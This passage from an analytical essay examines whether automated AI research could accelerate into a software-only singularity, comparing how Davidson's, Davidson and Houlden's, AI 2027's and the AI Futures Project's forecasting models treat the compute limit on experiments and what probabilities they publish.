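Progress accelerates if the loop's strength is above 1. If AI systems do all the research (ε = 1) and compute doesn't limit progress (α = 0), this condition reduces to r > 1. A loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2.

The example with merged code gives a rough value of ε. Research output in that example grew 2.8-fold, or 1.5 doublings. If most of that growth took two years and software tripled each year, software doubled 3.2 times in that time, so ε is about 1.5/3.2, or 0.47. The table combines this value with an r of 1.2 and the α of 0.45 from Greenblatt's formula.

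| | AI does part of the research (ε = 0.47) | AI does all of it (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute limits progress (α = 0.45) | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Compute does not limit progress (α = 0) | 0.56 | 1.2 |

With these inputs, the present loop has about a third of the strength it needs, which is less pessimistic than Naam's estimate. Partial automation accounts for slightly more of the weakness than compute does. Full automation would double the strength without any new chips, but the loop would still be too weak as long as compute limited progress. If r were 2, the top right figure would be 1.1, and the loop would be strong enough even with compute limiting progress. The value of ε is especially uncertain because it is based on the assumptions that AI speeds up only coding and that all the additional code is useful.

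Mowshowitz draws a very different conclusion from METR's assessment. He sees no clear bottleneck and writes that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until AI systems fully take over their own improvement. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could still appear. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automation is nearly complete by the end of that year.

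Such extrapolations concern the share of work done by AI. The loop becomes stronger as that share grows, so Naam's estimate may soon be outdated. But the share cannot exceed 100 percent, and the limit on experiments would matter most once AI does all the research, which has not happened at any laboratory.

METR's data cannot yet show whether the acceleration is self-reinforcing. METR's main analysis fits one growth rate to the period after October 2025, which is consistent with either a single increase in pace or an increase that is still continuing. If software normally triples in a year, two years' worth of progress is a little over three doublings. The worked example varied how fast the compute needed for testing grows, and doubling times barely differed over the first three doublings. The uncertainty in METR's estimate is much larger than those differences.

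### Other explanations for weak acceleration

If 12 times the individual productivity really led to only twice the pace of progress, compute would be one suspect among several.

Partial automation is the most obvious alternative. Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there are signs that AI systems will soon contribute more on their own. If AI made four-fifths of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would be only 3.75 times as fast, even with no shortage of chips. Researchers would spend three quarters of their time on the fifth that AI had not sped up.

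People also have to review what AI systems produce. If checking a result takes a tenth as long as producing it by hand did, research can become at most ten times as fast, however many AI systems there are. Review may take longer when AI systems work for hours without supervision, since an early mistake can invalidate everything that follows. Such mistakes seem to be common, since OpenAI's figures show that people had to intervene in more than half of even the successful long tasks.

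Poor research judgement has a similar effect. AI systems can complete many experiments that teach researchers little, as the agents in the NeurIPS projects did. The amount of work done by AI then rises much more steeply than useful research output.

Giving a laboratory more chips would help distinguish these explanations. If a shortage of chips is delaying experiments, progress should speed up soon after the new ones arrive. If human review is the bottleneck, the new chips would mostly produce more unreviewed results. Poor judgement would be harder to detect, because more chips would allow more experiments of every kind, including a few more successful ones. A better test would compare how much compute human and AI researchers use for each idea that works. METR's analysis of the bottlenecks might contain such evidence, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, as Mowshowitz points out.

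## How do forecasting models handle the limit on experiments?

No laboratory has fully automated its research, so forecasters use simulations to estimate what would happen if one did. Each simulation needs an assumption about the limit on experiments, and these assumptions differ greatly among the main models.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model is the oldest of these models. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published it in 2023. It simulates software research, hardware research and spending on chips together, and forecasts how long it will take to get from AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The median forecast is about three years, with an 80 percent range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Davidson and Houlden's model starts at the end of that period, with AI systems that have just taken over all AI research.

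Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It estimates that AI would take about one year to go from outperforming the best human programmers to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task. In December 2025, their organisation, the AI Futures Project, replaced this forecast with a new simulation, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025).

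### Physical compute in the role of capital

The Full Takeoff Model's treatment of experiments comes from the economics of automation. In its model of the wider economy, a fixed fraction of tasks needs machines and equipment that neither people nor AI systems can replace, so output has a ceiling even with unlimited AI labour. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited labour with no additional capital would raise the world's output about 6-fold and speed up hardware research about 100-fold. In software research, the physical compute used for experiments takes the place of capital.

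The stock of chips keeps growing in this model, so the ceiling keeps rising. If the stock stopped growing, labour would eventually become so abundant that only compute limited research. Research input would then be constant, and the growth law would reduce to

growth rate of software = constant × S^(−β)

Each software doubling would take 2^β times as long as the one before. In the notation of the two-stage model, e is 2^β, which is above 1 whenever ideas get harder to find. Davidson and Houlden's median value for β is 0.25, which gives an e of 1.19, close to the 1.2 in the worked example. Any model that combines the growth law with a fixed stock of physical compute and a ρ below 0 therefore implies that testing needs a growing amount of compute, whether or not its designers intended it.

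The result reverses if each software doubling also halves the compute per experiment. The ceiling then doubles each time software does, and e becomes 2^(β − λ). With Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6, e is 0.78, and progress keeps accelerating.

Davidson's forecast of less than a year from full automation to superintelligence assumed that AI would multiply software research effort more than tenfold, when software was already doubling about once a year. If ideas did not get harder to find, a tenfold speedup would produce ten doublings in a year, or a thousandfold improvement. A speedup capped at twofold would produce only two doublings, or a fourfold improvement.

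### Davidson and Houlden's fixed compute

Davidson and Houlden hold compute constant throughout. They assume that automation replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and they estimate how much this would initially speed up software progress. Their methods give speed-ups of 5 to 28 times for systems of roughly this ability, and they settle on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. They assume that software was doubling every three months before automation, measured by its effect on research labour, so the next doubling would take about eleven days in the median case.

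What happens next depends on r, which here measures the returns to labour alone. Their median estimate of r is 1.2. They start from 3, the value that remains after Davidson's deduction for experiment compute, and multiply it by 9/16 to allow for algorithms that researchers could only discover on larger machines. This factor comes from comparing two estimates of how fast image recognition became more efficient, one of which measured progress at a fixed level of performance. The multiplication gives about 1.7, which they lower to 1.2 to account for progress made before full automation. At this value, each doubling at first takes about 3 percent less time than the one before, and progress slows down again after a few orders of magnitude.

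In about 57 percent of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year. In 18 percent, at least ten years do. They attribute half of recent progress to growing compute, so three years of overall progress means six years of software progress. Allowing for retraining hardly changes the results. In a version where AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, the probability of at least ten years of progress within one year rises to 32 percent, but that version also assumes a higher r and more room for improvement.

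All the simulations set ρ to 0, so adding labour never runs into a ceiling. In his Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson says 0 is probably "a bit too high". The table repeats one of the simulations' calculations with lower values of ρ and with α at one half. Like the original calculation, it counts the thirtyfold increase in researchers as about eightfold because of duplicated work, so labour rises about 230-fold in all.

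| ρ | Initial speed-up | r needed for acceleration | Probability that r is high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1.0 | 58% |
| −0.1 | 11 | 1.4 | 44% |
| −0.2 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 27% |
| −0.4 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 0% |

The required r rises because labour has less effect on research once it is abundant. The last column uses Davidson and Houlden's distribution for r, which runs from 0.4 to 3.6. A ρ of −0.2 is within the range that Davidson considers likely, but it more than halves the probability of any acceleration after the initial jump. It has less effect on the size of the jump, which stays close to Davidson and Houlden's median of 8.

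With ρ at −0.2 and r and λ at their medians, software would double about 14 times in the first year. That is roughly three and a half years of software progress, or less than two years of overall progress. This calculation leaves out any reduction in the compute that experiments need.

### Speed-ups based on surveys

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast progress in two steps rather than with a production function. They first estimate how long human researchers with a fixed stock of hardware would need to get from each milestone to the next, and then how much AI systems would speed up the work.

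| Milestone | Years of human work to the next milestone | Speed-up of software research |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 | 250 |
| Superintelligence | – | 2,000 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland account for limited experiment compute in their estimates of how much AI speeds up research. They expect the superhuman coder to make coding about a hundred times as fast but research as a whole only five times as fast, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Much of the gain in research speed comes from reallocating chips. Today a company divides its chips among several teams, partly because each team spends a lot of time writing code. If coding took almost no time, the company could give all its chips to the most important project, and a team that used to have a fifth of them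 could work about five times as fast.

For the superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland start from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that having a tenth of the compute would reduce their pace to 60 percent. They lower this to 40 percent because research at the leading companies uses more compute. They then estimate that researchers who think 30 times as fast, and so have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought, would make progress about seven times as fast. Having more and better researchers raises the total speedup to about 25 times. They also tried multiplying separate gains from debugging, smaller experiments and better choices, but rejected the resulting speedup of 417 times as too high.

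The 40 percent matches Greenblatt's figure, and the last two speed-ups in the table exceed the maximum it implies, which is about 22 if ρ is −0.4 and 208 if ρ is −0.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland justify these speed-ups with better research taste, the skill of choosing experiments. The researchers they surveyed guessed that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if all its staff had the research taste of its best researcher rather than its median one. Two more steps of that size multiply the pace by about ten, from 25 to 250.

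They use the same argument against Amdahl's law. If half of researchers' time goes to experiments and AI cannot shorten that half, research can still become more than twice as fast when each experiment is much more valuable. This is correct, because better choices of experiment reduce the number of tests needed for each software doubling. But the speedup requires that much better experiments exist and that AI systems can recognise them in advance. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe that taste in experiments could improve at least a thousandfold beyond the best humans, but they extrapolated this from a few researchers' guesses about their colleagues.

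The forecast depends heavily on this extrapolation. With the speed-ups in the table, the two steps from superhuman researcher to superintelligence together take about half a year. If the speed-up never rose above 25, the same 114 years of human work would take more than four and a half years.

### Simulating teams that choose experiments

In early 2024, Lifland wrote a different model, which simulates the experiments themselves. It comes closest to the two-stage model, but the *AI 2027* forecast does not use its results. According to *Pseudocode for the model*, ten research teams draw on a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each of which takes a certain time to design, program, run and analyse. Better AI shortens every step except the run, though closer monitoring can end some runs early.

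Each team can run at most three experiments at once. If an experiment takes three weeks on average, the ten teams together finish at most ten a week, however fast their AI systems work. Once they reach that limit, they can progress faster only by shortening the experiments or choosing better ones.

A team with taste T looks at T random experiments and runs the one with the largest expected efficiency gain per unit of time spent preparing and analysing it. The typical choice is in the top 7 percent of the pool when T is 10 and in the top 0.07 percent when T is 1,000. Better taste helps more when the best experiments are much better than the rest. The best experiments also get used up, so the number needed per doubling falls only if taste improves faster than the pool gets worse. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered this approach promising but did not have time to explore it in detail.

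### Taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model turns this contest into a formula. It assumes that

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput combines coding labour and experiment compute in a CES function with a median ρ of about −0.16, so faster coding alone can raise throughput only up to a limit. Taste multiplies throughput and is not subject to that limit. The AI Futures Project uses the term "taste-only singularity" for the case where improvements in taste keep progress accelerating without more compute or better coding.

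Suppose throughput is constant, and taste doubles m times with each software doubling. The growth law then becomes

growth rate of software = constant × S^(m − β)

In the two-stage notation, e is 2^(β − m). Progress accelerates if m is above β, meaning that taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. At the median values of 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, each software doubling takes about 5 percent longer than the one before. The AI Futures Project measures progress in doublings of the research speed-up, each of which corresponds to about four software doublings and takes 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of the simulations, m is above β and software doublings get shorter.

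The *AI 2027* forecast implied that each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new simulations, 17 percent are at least that fast. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change to a lower estimate of how quickly taste improves, based on how fast AI systems have passed through the human range at other tasks. Adding experiment compute to the model also delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by about a year. In January 2026, the Project corrected an error in the comparison with *AI 2027*, which made the new model's takeoff slightly slower.

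Unlike the two forecasts from earlier in 2025, the AI Futures Model lets compute grow. Many simulations therefore reach superintelligence fairly quickly without a taste-only singularity, while in others progress stalls until more chips arrive. With Lifland's parameters, 26 percent of simulations go from fully automated coding to superintelligence within one year, and 43 percent do so within three. He raises these figures to 30 and 60 percent because AI might automate the design and production of hardware, and a company with abundant labour might switch to research that needs less compute. The model does not include either possibility.

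Kokotajlo trusts the model less on how fast takeoff will be than on when coding will be automated. He wrote that the conditions for a software-only singularity needed more thought, and he expected arguments about how to model takeoff to matter more than any data from the following year.

### Which models can represent the three cases?

In the two-stage model, the outcome depends on whether testing time shrinks, stays constant or grows from one doubling to the next.

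| Model | Compute for experiments | Can labour replace it? | Testing time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | grows | partly, up to a ceiling | grows if the stock of chips is fixed |
| Davidson and Houlden | fixed | yes, without a ceiling | not separate from design time |
| *AI 2027* forecast | fixed | forecasters' judgement | included in the speed-ups |
| AI Futures Model | grows | partly, but taste has no such ceiling | can shrink, stay constant or grow |

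Davidson and Houlden's model can still produce an acceleration, but it is temporary because r falls as software approaches its limits. They acknowledge that r might fall much sooner if many orders of magnitude of improvement required huge experiments that nobody could run. But their simulations reduce r by the same amount with each doubling, which leaves out any sudden switch in the bottleneck from thinking to testing.

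The *AI 2027* forecast could account for tests that need increasing amounts of compute only if its authors lowered the later speed-ups by hand. The AI Futures Model covers all three cases, but only through the number of tests that good research taste makes unnecessary. None of the four models has a parameter for how the FLOP needed per test change as software improves, so a forecaster with a view on whether small models can replace near-frontier experiments has to express it by adjusting r, ρ or taste.

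Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated r at about 4 in 2025, compared with Davidson and Houlden's 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that most estimates measure how much less compute new algorithms need to match old systems, and so undervalue progress towards abilities that old algorithms could not reach with any amount of compute. Davidson and Houlden double their estimate to allow for new abilities, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider too small an adjustment. However, experiments on new abilities are also the least likely to need less compute as software improves. Giving these gains more weight raises r, but it may also raise e, and the models include only the first effect.

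### Stated probabilities

Forecasters have published a range of probabilities for a software-only singularity, but most of them describe different events.

| Forecast | Probability | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | about 70% | software-only singularity, probably lasting two or three orders of magnitude |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | 30–60% | software-only singularity, if no one intervenes |
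| Davidson, in Forethought's note (2025) | 10–40% | effective training compute grows by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware |
| Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) | about 50% | progress accelerates through software alone |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | about 60% | at least three years of progress in one, with fixed compute |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | about 20% | at least ten years of progress in one, with fixed compute |
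| Greenblatt | about 50% | a software-only singularity with gains of more than 500-fold above trend is feasible |
| AI Futures Project (2025) | 38% | better taste alone makes progress accelerate |
| Lifland (2025) | 30% | from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, with growing compute |

Kokotajlo and Lifland cite Davidson's 2023 figure as 65 percent, a small difference.

Part of the apparent disagreement between Greenblatt and Davidson comes from their different definitions. Greenblatt's 50 percent is for a 500-fold improvement with no time limit. That is 2.7 orders of magnitude, or about five years of software progress at the rate he assumes. Davidson's 10 to 40 percent is compatible with this because it is for five orders of magnitude, an improvement 200 times as large, within a year. His estimate also fits his simulations with Houlden. Effective compute has recently grown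 about tenfold a year, so five orders of magnitude is about five years of progress. The simulations give a 57 percent chance of three years of progress in one year and an 18 percent chance of ten.

Two of the models still differ meaningfully. With compute held fixed, progress accelerates at first in about 58 percent of Davidson and Houlden's simulations but in only 38 percent of the AI Futures Project's. The second figure excludes gains from better coding, but the Project expects these to matter less and less as compute for experiments becomes scarce.

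Sceptics have mostly not given probabilities. Epoch AI instead estimated an upper limit on the gain in efficiency, and Naam estimated how much stronger the feedback loop would have to be to produce a software-only singularity. The table also omits Tadepalli's 49 percent because he does not treat it as a probability.

The forecasts in the table are also less independent than they look. Greenblatt and Lifland reviewed Davidson and Houlden's paper, which uses the *AI 2027* speed-ups as evidence for its own. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the interviews that Forethought published. Both forecasts rely on guesses by a handful of researchers about how research would go with much less compute or much more labour. If those guesses are wrong about how much experiments limit research, most of the probabilities are wrong in the same direction.
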